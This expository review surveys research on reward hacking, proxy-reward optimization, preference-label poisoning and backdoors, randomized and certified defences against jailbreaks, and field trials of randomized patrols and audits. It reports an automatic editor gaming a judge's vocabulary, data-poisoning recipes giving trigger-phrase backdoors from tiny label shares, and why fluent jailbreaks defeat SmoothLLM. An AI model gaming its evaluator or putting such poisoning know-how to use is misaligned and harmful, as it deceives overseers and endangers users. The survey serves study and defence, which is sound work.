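An error on common answers does much more damage than one on rare answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with an exact calculation on an imaginary model with only five outputs.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
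| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs. Proxy B is nearly perfect, except that it gives the top score to the most common output, which is worthless.

The cumulative probabilities determine the result of best-of-N. Under proxy A, for example, 96% of the base's outputs score no higher than c and 80% score lower, so the best of eight is c with probability 0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸, or 55%. The next table shows the results for several values of N and for two other rules.

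| Rule | True reward with proxy A | True reward with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain draw | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best of 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Best of 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| Best of 64 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 0.79 | 0 |
| Lowest-scored of 4 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

With proxy A, selecting from more samples improves results up to N = 8. Results then decline, and with about 90 samples or more they are worse than a plain draw. With proxy B, every extra sample makes results worse.

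Wahi also tracks the true reward of a policy with a KL penalty as the penalty weakens. With proxy A, the true reward peaks at about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. With proxy B, it falls from the start and ends at 0.09. A third method, a simple stand-in for rewriting a model's instructions, can shift probability only along one fixed direction. With proxy A, this restriction keeps the policy from concentrating on the rare output e, and the true reward ends at 0.60. With proxy B, the restriction doesn't keep the policy from concentrating on the common output a, and the true reward ends at 0.04.

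Here too, a limit on KL divergence doesn't separate the good policies from the bad ones. A policy that always produces the worthless output *a* has a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats from the base, because the base already produces that output half the time. The best-of-8 policy with proxy A has a divergence of 1.11 nats and earns more than twice as much as the base.

A plain draw is the best choice only for someone who is limited to best-of-N and fairly sure of having proxy B. The 0.2-quantilizer has a higher average reward than a plain draw if the probability of having proxy A is above 39%, and so does choosing the lowest-scored of four draws if that probability is below 41%. At least one of these methods therefore beats the plain draw at every probability. The rewards in the example include no catastrophic outcome. If output e were worth −1,000, a plain draw would average −4.7, and the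 quantilizer with proxy A would average −24.

The five-output example is a calculation, and Wahi reports no new experiments on language models. Wahi describes an earlier case from a working system in which an automatic editor rewrote a model's instructions to increase a judge's approval rate. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new instructions copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

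### Errors that reverse a training update

Unlike selection, which leaves the model unchanged, training on a faulty reward builds the fault into the model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that much of the damage comes from small sign flips in otherwise reasonable training.

In widely used training methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

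Suppose four answers are truly worth 2, 4, 6 and 8, for an average of 5. If the reward model mistakenly scores the worst answer 8, the average rises to 6.5. The worst answer's advantage changes from −3 to +1.5, so training now reinforces it. The answer worth 6 falls below the new average, so training suppresses it even though its score is correct. An ordinary reward-model error like this reverses only some updates, while OpenAI's sign flip reversed all of them.

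Ono and colleagues estimate how easily the sign of each answer's advantage could flip. A reward model typically ends by computing a weighted sum of the answer's features. Let A be an answer's advantage and d the distance between its features and the group's average features. The smallest change in the weights that would reverse the sign of A has size |A|/d. The sign is therefore unreliable when an answer's score is close to the group's average but its features are far from the average.

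Their method, SignCert-PO, replaces the size of each advantage with its worst value when the weights may be wrong by up to ε:

|A| − ε · d

If the result is positive, training moves in the original direction but less strongly, and if it is negative, training moves in the opposite direction. The researchers set ε in each batch to reverse the updates for a chosen fraction of the answers (40% in one experiment).

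The experiments tested the method on summarizing online posts and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). A stronger model compared each result with a human-written reference. The same model had labelled the pairs of answers used to train the reward model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. "Best rival" is the highest score among three other remedies for reward hacking.

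| Task and model | Before reward training | Ordinary training | Best rival | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

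On general instructions, ordinary training made both models worse. Reverting to the model from before training would have achieved half of SignCert-PO's improvement over ordinary training for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger one. On summaries, reverting would have given up a large gain for three of the four models.

The researchers also tracked how often the reward model agreed with the stronger judge during training. When they trained the smallest model the ordinary way, the reward model's accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance level. Under SignCert-PO it stayed at around 60%. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have avoided the collapse but still produced a lower true reward than SignCert-PO reached. SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty, since the true reward collapsed under both methods at the weakest penalty they tried. They also used the stronger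 judge to choose the settings for every method, including SignCert-PO.

SignCert-PO would not detect a complete reversal of the reward model, whether a coding error or deliberately poisoned feedback caused it. Changing the sign of every weight in the last step leaves |A| and d unchanged, so the method would treat the reversed reward model as equally reliable and train the language model in the wrong direction.

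### Errors that help

Some errors in a reward speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs gain probability when training follows the gradient of the average reward. In the simplest version of their model, an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, grows at a rate of

(probability of the output) × (its advantage)

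A common output with a mediocre reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rare output with an excellent one. Suppose half of a model's outputs are a mediocre answer with a reward of 0.5, 1% are the best answer, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.26. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, about 16 times the best answer's rate of 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near a mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time.

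Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0. The average reward falls to 0.01, the mediocre answer's logit starts to shrink, and the best answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.0099. The error speeds up training and steers it more toward the best answer. For the same reason, giving partial credit for partly correct answers can slow training if the model produces them far more often than fully correct ones.

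Other errors make almost no difference. If an output's score is wrong but still below the model's initial average score, training will usually suppress the output. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because an output's influence is proportional to its probability. But the probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially as training continues. Best-of-N with a large N is even more sensitive to rare errors, because it picks the highest-scoring output from many samples.

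Shang and colleagues used their categories to design new accuracy measures for reward models. The measures give more weight to wrong rankings that are likely to do harm. They usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory covers a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients.

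The error in the example helps because the proxy still scores the best answer highest, so a reversed reward, which scores the worst answer highest, would not be useful.

### Training on random rewards

A more surprising result seemed to suggest that the reward hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, as is normal in such training, raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points. Assigning the rewards at random raised it by 21.4 points.

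Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%, but the lower limit still protects it from large falls. Random rewards raise probabilities as often as they lower them, so the changes roughly cancel for rare tokens but on balance favour tokens that were already likely.

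The training therefore strengthened the model's existing habits. One was reasoning by writing computer code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to more than 90%. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* notes that accuracy on MATH-500 rose along with this habit. Two other model families, Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing from rewards that helped Qwen.

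Random rewards made the model *less* random, so they are very different from random actions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes updates under random rewards as mainly changing the entropy of the model's outputs, without using any information in the reward.

Part of the gain probably came from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the improvement on MATH-500 and tested whether Qwen had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. Much of the remaining gain came from adapting to a chat format that had lowered the model's starting score.

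*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular network layers, where training appears to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. This is compatible with the explanation based on GRPO's limit, because a method that strengthens a model's existing habits will also strengthen recall if that is already one of them.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new arithmetic problems generated with random numbers, so that it could not rely on memorized answers. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, beyond what the original model could achieve even with repeated attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which gave 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, quickly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. Replacing the inverted reward with a random one would have prevented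 most of that damage, but stopping the training would have done the same without the instability.

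## Experiments with attackers: poisoned feedback and randomised defences

An attacker can reverse part of a system's reward without changing its code. Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, in which someone has marked one of two answers as better. If an attacker swaps these labels on one topic, the model can learn to reward the worse answers on that topic alone.

The standard training method assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

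1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

and looks for the rewards r that best fit the recorded choices. Suppose people prefer a polite answer to an insulting one 90% of the time, and an attacker flips a random share of the labels on such pairs.

| Labels flipped on this topic | Recorded preference for the polite answer | Learned reward advantage of politeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.8 |
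| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 30% | −0.8 |
| All | 10% | −2.2 |

If the model learns the topic separately from others, the attacker reverses the reward on that topic by flipping more than half of its labels. That means flipping more than 12.5% of all labels if the topic makes up a quarter of the data, or more than 0.5% if it makes up a hundredth.

### A hostile training platform

Many developers train models with software or services that other people wrote. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) simulated a platform that corrupts its users' data. A user uploads honest preference pairs to reduce hate speech. A classifier hidden in the platform finds the pairs that involve hate speech and flips some of them before training the reward model.

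The dataset had 6,192 pairs, a quarter of them involving hate speech. The researchers trained two small reward models and measured how often each agreed with human choices on a general test set.

| Hate-speech pairs flipped | Share of all pairs | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
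| 75% | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| All | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

A user who checked only overall accuracy might miss the attack, since GPT-2's overall accuracy fell by just over three points even when the platform flipped every hate-speech pair. Testing the reward model on hate-speech pairs that the user had kept back would reveal more.

The researchers then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2. Flipping 6.25% of the pairs noticeably changed the scores an honest reward model gave the trained models' answers. Flipping all the hate-speech pairs generally lowered the scores, although the largest version's scores moved towards zero instead. This is weak evidence about the text itself, because the honest reward model agreed with people only about two thirds of the time and no human raters judged the answers.

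### Small shares of the data

Larger models are vulnerable too. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets to make language models write longer answers. Answers from three models with up to 13 billion parameters became 25% to 163% longer. Some of the flips were unnecessary because training depends only on the labels' combined effect. Removing them cut the number of flips by 8% to 30%. The answers were still longer than normal in every case, though in one the increase halved.

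An attacker needs even fewer labels to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Honest data never contains the phrase, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the attacker's labels. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier work that planted backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of preference pairs.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on two stages of training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In the second, it learns from preference pairs, for example by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that a model with 1.7 billion parameters obeyed when the trigger was present.

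| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs flipped | Requests obeyed after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

There were 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22 of them.

The results were different when the researchers trained a reward model on the pairs and then optimised the language model against it. Flipping 5% of the pairs had almost no effect by itself. When the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples, the backdoor worked in the larger models but not in the smallest. A developer who tested each stage separately would therefore underestimate the danger. Sanderson and colleagues point out that training on rewards from fixed rules, such as checking a final answer, uses no preference labels that this kind of attacker could flip.

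### Randomising after the reward is captured

If an attacker has poisoned only the preference data, sampling from the model saved before preference training avoids the poison completely, because that model never saw the data. This fails if the attacker reached an earlier stage of training. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples made the fine-tuned model obey more than 90% of requests containing the trigger. Clean preference training then brought that figure close to zero, so going back to the earlier model would have restored the backdoor.

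A simple calculation suggests that adding noise to the poisoned model is less effective. Suppose the model obeys every triggered request. If operators replace a fifth of its answers with answers sampled from a clean model, it still obeys 80% of those requests. Developers can also raise the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of a model's outputs. If a model chooses between a harmful answer with 99% probability and a refusal with 1%, doubling the temperature lowers the harmful answer's probability only to 91%.

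Randomness can help more when the attack leaves traces. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an attacker who makes a chosen action the best by a set margin while changing the rewards as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes. With the ten actions worth 1 to 10, an attacker who wants the worst action to lead by 1 point would raise its reward to 7.8, lower the rewards of the best four to 6.8 each, and leave the other five unchanged.

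The four-way tie is a clue because any action tied for second place might be one that the attacker pushed down. When actions don't affect what happens next, the defence with the best guarantee chooses with equal probability among the top action and all those tied for second. The attacker added 6.8 points to the worst action and took a total of 6.8 points from the best four, so the average of the five is 7 with or without the attack.

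| Rule | True average if nobody attacked | True average after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top action | 7.8 | 1 |
| Draw from the top action and the tied four | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Draw from the tied four only | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| Draw from all ten | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The third rule isn't part of the paper. It lowers the guarantee by only 0.2 points and does much better after an attack, so operators who are fairly sure that an attack took place should leave out the top action. Picking one of the tied four without randomising also guarantees 6.8, so most of the benefit comes from recognising the attack rather than from the random draw.

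Banihashem and colleagues tested the general version of their defence in small simulated worlds. In a chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defence 0.03, so the defence recovered about 60% of the loss. The defence has to assume a maximum for the attacker's margin, and if the true margin is larger, it follows the attacker's policy. Noise in the rewards can hide the ties, and an attacker who knew about the defence could make a slightly larger change that left no ties.

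### Limiting the damage from flipped labels

Developers can also limit what poisoned labels do during training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses DPO for models in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant. In these models, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. That shift is at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting. If the gradient from the clean data has size g at the attacker's target, the attacker must flip at least g/(2β) labels to keep the model there. With g = 100 and β = 0.1, that is 500 labels.

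Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also use this fact for defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Their method removes the K pairs whose labels would shift training most if flipped. It doesn't need to know which labels the attacker changed. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

The paper proves a limit on how far training with the defence can depart from training on the full clean data. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs, of which 100 could each shift the gradient by 1 and the rest by 0.2. Without the defence, an attacker who flips 100 pairs can move the average gradient by up to 0.01. Removing the 100 most influential pairs cuts the attacker's effect to about 0.002, but losing the information in those pairs can shift the average by up to 0.012. The general limit is therefore higher with the defence. Trimming helps if the remaining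 pairs carry nearly the same information, and in the experiments it helped most when the attacker had concentrated on influential pairs.

### Randomised smoothing

Attackers can also leave training alone and alter the inputs of a finished system. They might change an image so slightly that no person would notice, yet make a classifier give the wrong answer. Randomised smoothing is a defence with a mathematical guarantee against such changes. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, it works with any classifier:

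1. Make many copies of the input and add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Classify all the copies and return the most common answer.
3. Use the counts to calculate a lower limit p₁ on the true share of the winning answer and an upper limit p₂ on that of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius within which no change to the input can alter the winner.

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the formula for the radius:

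r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the input barely changes the set of noisy copies. Moving the input by a distance d can lower the winner's position on the bell curve by at most d/σ. A move of 0.64 can lower it from 1.28 to 0, where the winner's share is 50%, so any smaller move leaves the winner with a majority.

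The radius is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the numbers in an image. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single number by almost 0.64. An attacker who changed every number in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image equally could change each by less than half a step, where ordinary image files divide the brightness range into 255 steps.

Certifying a larger radius requires more noisy copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 copies of each image, with a 0.1% risk that a certificate is wrong. At that risk and σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of about 1.6 with 10,000 copies but only 0.9 with 200.

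Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a system classifies correctly with a guarantee covering all changes up to a given radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times the speed. With a classifier trained on noisy images, one earlier method in its comparison certifies 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images against changes that add up to 0.5 across all the pixels, but only 29.2% against changes that add up to 3. Without such training, it certifies 10.2% at the smaller radius, about the same as the accuracy of random guessing among the ten classes.

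### Choosing among several models

A system can also pick one of several models at random for each input. An attacker who doesn't know which model will answer has to find a change to the input that fools as many of them as possible. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides can randomise, so the minimax reasoning about guards and attackers applies here too. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, when the attacker is penalised for changing inputs, choosing randomly between a classifier and a second one suited to the attack on the first can do better than using the first alone.

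How much mixing helps depends on how the models' weaknesses overlap. A random mixture never fails more often than its members do on average when each faces the attack that works best against it. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also proves a lower limit. If attacks succeed against each of three models 60% of the time, an even mixture fails between 20% and 60% of the time. If the models aren't equally robust, mixing may be pointless. When attacks succeed against one model 30% of the time and against another 90%, no mixture of the two can fail less than 30% of the time, and an even mixture could fail 60% of the time.

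*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested a mixture that picks one of three promising image classifiers at random, with equal probability. Image changes designed to fool one classifier reduced its accuracy to almost zero but left the others about 87% accurate, so attacking a single classifier would leave the mixture about 58% accurate. A standard attack on the mixture reduced its accuracy to 43.36%, about the same as that of a single classifier trained to resist attacks. An attack designed for random mixtures reduced it to 14.88%, because many small changes could fool more than one classifier at once.

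### Attackers who average over the noise

Many randomised defences have failed in a similar way. Attackers often look for a harmful change by measuring how small adjustments affect a system's output, and randomness hides those effects. But an attacker who can repeat the measurement can average out the noise. If the noise is ten times as large as the effect, averaging 10,000 measurements reduces it to a tenth of the effect. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this approach in 2018 to break two randomised image defences.

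Researchers now expect tests to include adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with the defence in mind. Tests of language model defences often fall short of this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on a fixed collection of old attack prompts. It reports that automated searches and human attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. The 12 used a variety of methods, so the result is better evidence about weak testing than about randomness in particular.

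SmoothLLM, a randomised defence for language models, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the responses comply with a harmful request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM halved the success rate of one attack that uses natural-sounding prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. An adaptive attack was no stronger than ordinary ones, but this may be partly because the researchers optimised it against a stand-in for SmoothLLM.

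*CCJA* (2025) found that SmoothLLM works well against prompts containing strings of odd characters but poorly against fluent ones. The voting explains this difference. Suppose SmoothLLM makes ten randomly changed copies of each prompt, and an attack succeeds if it works on at least six. If an odd-character prompt has a 20% chance of working on each copy, the vote reduces its success rate to 0.6%, but if a fluent prompt has an 80% chance, the vote raises its success rate to 97%.

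*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a newer defence that disrupts a prompt and then repairs it before the model answers. The researchers tested it against established attacks and one adaptive attack. They chose an adaptive attack that needs no access to the model's internal workings because they believed only such attacks could adapt to their defence.

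Defenders of certified smoothing can reply that averaging doesn't defeat it. The guarantee covers every change within the radius, however the attacker finds it. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports results consistent with this from a test on software that detects network intrusions. The share of inputs that withstood attack was higher than the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since only the certified accuracy counts inputs that the system got wrong before any attack. The attacks were also fixed and designed against a different model, so the test was only a plausibility check on the certificates.

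The guarantee also applies only within the radius, and an attacker who rewrites a whole prompt is far outside any radius that covers a few characters. The protected answer can still be wrong. If a poisoned classifier gives the attacker's answer for 90% of noisy copies, smoothing with σ = 0.5 protects that answer within the same radius of 0.64.

Protection against poisoning requires a certificate for the training process. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates certificates against an attacker who alters data while a system is learning and adapts to the system's progress. The paper applies this method to a reward model trained on Helpsteer, a public set of human ratings of chatbot answers. The reward was a weighted sum of features from an existing language model, so training it was much simpler than training all of a large model's weights.

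## Field evidence: random patrols, screening and audits

Police forces and regulators also face opponents who study their defences and adapt. Some agencies choose at random which places to guard or which firms to check, and a few have worked with researchers to measure the results.

### Dogs and checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Los Angeles International Airport has eight terminals and several entrance roads, and its police have too few officers and dogs to cover them all at once. In August 2007 they began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints and send bomb-sniffing dogs. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how it works.

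ARMOR treats each time slot as a Stackelberg game in which the police commit first. The police enter the number of dogs or checkpoints available. Security experts rate how good or bad an attack on each target would be for each side, both when the target is guarded and when it is not. They also describe several types of attacker, such as well-funded terrorists and amateurs, and estimate how likely each type is.

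In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, an attack on an unguarded target is worth 30 to the attacker and −20 to the police, and an attack on a guarded one is worth −10 and 5. If the police guard the target with probability c, the attacker's average gain is

30(1 − c) − 10c = 30 − 40c

This falls to zero at c = 0.75. If all eight terminals had these values, six dogs could cover each terminal 75% of the time, and an attacker would do no better by attacking than by staying away. Real terminals differ in value, so ARMOR searches for the coverage probabilities that leave the police best off after each type of attacker has picked its best target. It then uses those probabilities to draw a random schedule.

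Officers can require or forbid particular checkpoints, but in practice they did not change the schedules. They did object to an early version that planned the dog patrols in minute detail, and preferred one that gave them room to respond to events.

The new schedules were harder to predict. The police had previously staffed one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and followed a fixed, repeating sequence, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Jain and colleagues describe the old schedules as a cycle with some random variation, but they too found a clear pattern. No checkpoint ever appeared in the same place two days running, so anyone who saw one knew that road would be clear the next day.

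Jain and colleagues also compared ARMOR with uniform random scheduling, using the values from the airport's dog patrols. The police scored an average of −1.47 with six dogs visiting terminals uniformly at random, and 1.11 with three dogs on ARMOR's schedule. This comparison assumes that attackers want what the experts think they want and always choose the best target. Taylor and colleagues report a test in which volunteers played against the schedules in pirates-and-treasure games for money. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform ones in every version of the game, but the volunteers may not have behaved as terrorists would.

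### Counting attacks that never happen

Neither comparison measures whether the airport became safer. The available field data are records of what the police found at checkpoints. Police detected four drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. In January 2009, they found firearms in seven stops, including one that turned up 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle.

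These figures don't isolate the effect of randomising. Taylor and colleagues note that a larger security budget allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once instead of one, and more checkpoints would find more drugs and guns on any schedule. Jain and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions, because the number of checkpoints varied.

The number of people caught is an ambiguous measure, because it rises if the police get better at catching offenders but falls if offenders stay away. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to know how many attacks the security prevented. They could in principle turn ARMOR on and off and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues call this "at best impractical and at worst unethical".

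Terrorist attacks are also too rare for a simple count to show whether a random schedule works. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average, and a random schedule halves that rate. The chance of five years without an attack then rises from 78% to 88%, so five such years would be only slight evidence that the schedule worked.

### Patrol boats and park rangers

The University of Southern California research group that built ARMOR also built PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began using in the port of Boston in April 2011. The program chooses routes that start and end at the base, and an activity for each area on the way (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*). A boat may pass through an area or stay longer, and staying longer protects that area better but leaves less time for others.

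PROTECT allows for attackers who make mistakes by modeling their choices with a soft-max rule, in which the probability of choosing a target is proportional to exp(λ × the attacker's expected gain). At λ = 1.5, which An and colleagues used in simulations, an attacker choosing between targets worth 2 and 1 would pick the better one 82% of the time.

The Coast Guard's patrol records show a weekly pattern under the old schedules, with few patrols on the second day and many on the fifth. Valuable targets received more visits than others on some days and fewer on other days. Under PROTECT, the gap on the second day disappeared, and the more valuable areas received more visits throughout the week.

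Users sometimes mistook randomness for a fault. One noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. But a program that draws 60 start times uniformly from 24 hours will, on average, leave about two of the hours unused.

The evidence that PROTECT reduced harm is weaker. A Coast Guard team that plays attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews had documented no illicit activity before PROTECT and reported some afterwards, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff. But the mock attackers had also given crews better guidance on patrolling, and An and colleagues credit the guidance and the program jointly. The Coast Guard had also redrawn its patrol areas and changed what crews did in them. The increase in reports may mean that crews became more observant, but it does not establish that crime fell.

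According to an undated U.S. Coast Guard description, apparently from about 2012, Boston was still using PROTECT, and New York and Los Angeles–Long Beach were testing it. The description is too old to show whether any port uses the program today, and the published evaluations of ARMOR are even older.

The same group later developed PAWS, which plans ranger patrols against poachers. In field tests in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas that PAWS had rated high-risk than in those rated low-risk. This supports the program's forecasts, but the tests did not compare random patrols with predictable ones or measure whether poachers killed fewer animals.

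### Checkpoints for drunk drivers

Road accidents are common enough for researchers to measure harm directly. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of checkpoints for drunk drivers, covering 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations always used the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week as far as possible. Others rotated among the three places on random days, following the researchers' schedule. A control group ran no campaign.

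The table gives the change compared with the control group, during the campaign and the 90 days after it.

| Stations | Accidents at night | Deaths at night |
|---|---|---|
| All stations with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | No significant change | No significant change |

The 17% and 25% figures apply to rotating checkpoints alone in the paper's abstract, but to all stations with checkpoints in its main text. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

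Control stations averaged about 0.03 accidents per night, so a 35% reduction is roughly one fewer accident per station every three months, which no single station could have detected.

The trial also shows why arrests are a poor measure of success. Where stations used fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as checks became more frequent. Accidents did not fall significantly, so drivers were probably taking other roads rather than driving drunk less often. Where stations rotated their checkpoints, arrests per night held steady while accidents fell.

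Unpredictability may not explain the whole reduction, because the rotating stations also covered three roads instead of one. A published timetable covering all three might have achieved part of it, but the trial had no comparison group for measuring how much.

Whether it is best to spread checkpoints widely can depend on what drivers believe about enforcement. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn about the police and used it to simulate other campaigns. Given what drivers believed at the time, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that the police were checking every road. If drivers had correctly understood how intense and how long campaigns would be, the best one would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road.

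### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. This gave plants influence over their auditors, who risked losing a client if they reported too much pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

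Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. So some auditors were probably inventing their readings. Their reports on airborne particles put 73% of plants just under the legal limit, at 75–100% of it. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

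The trial included 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system with four parts:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

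| Result, compared with back-checks | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

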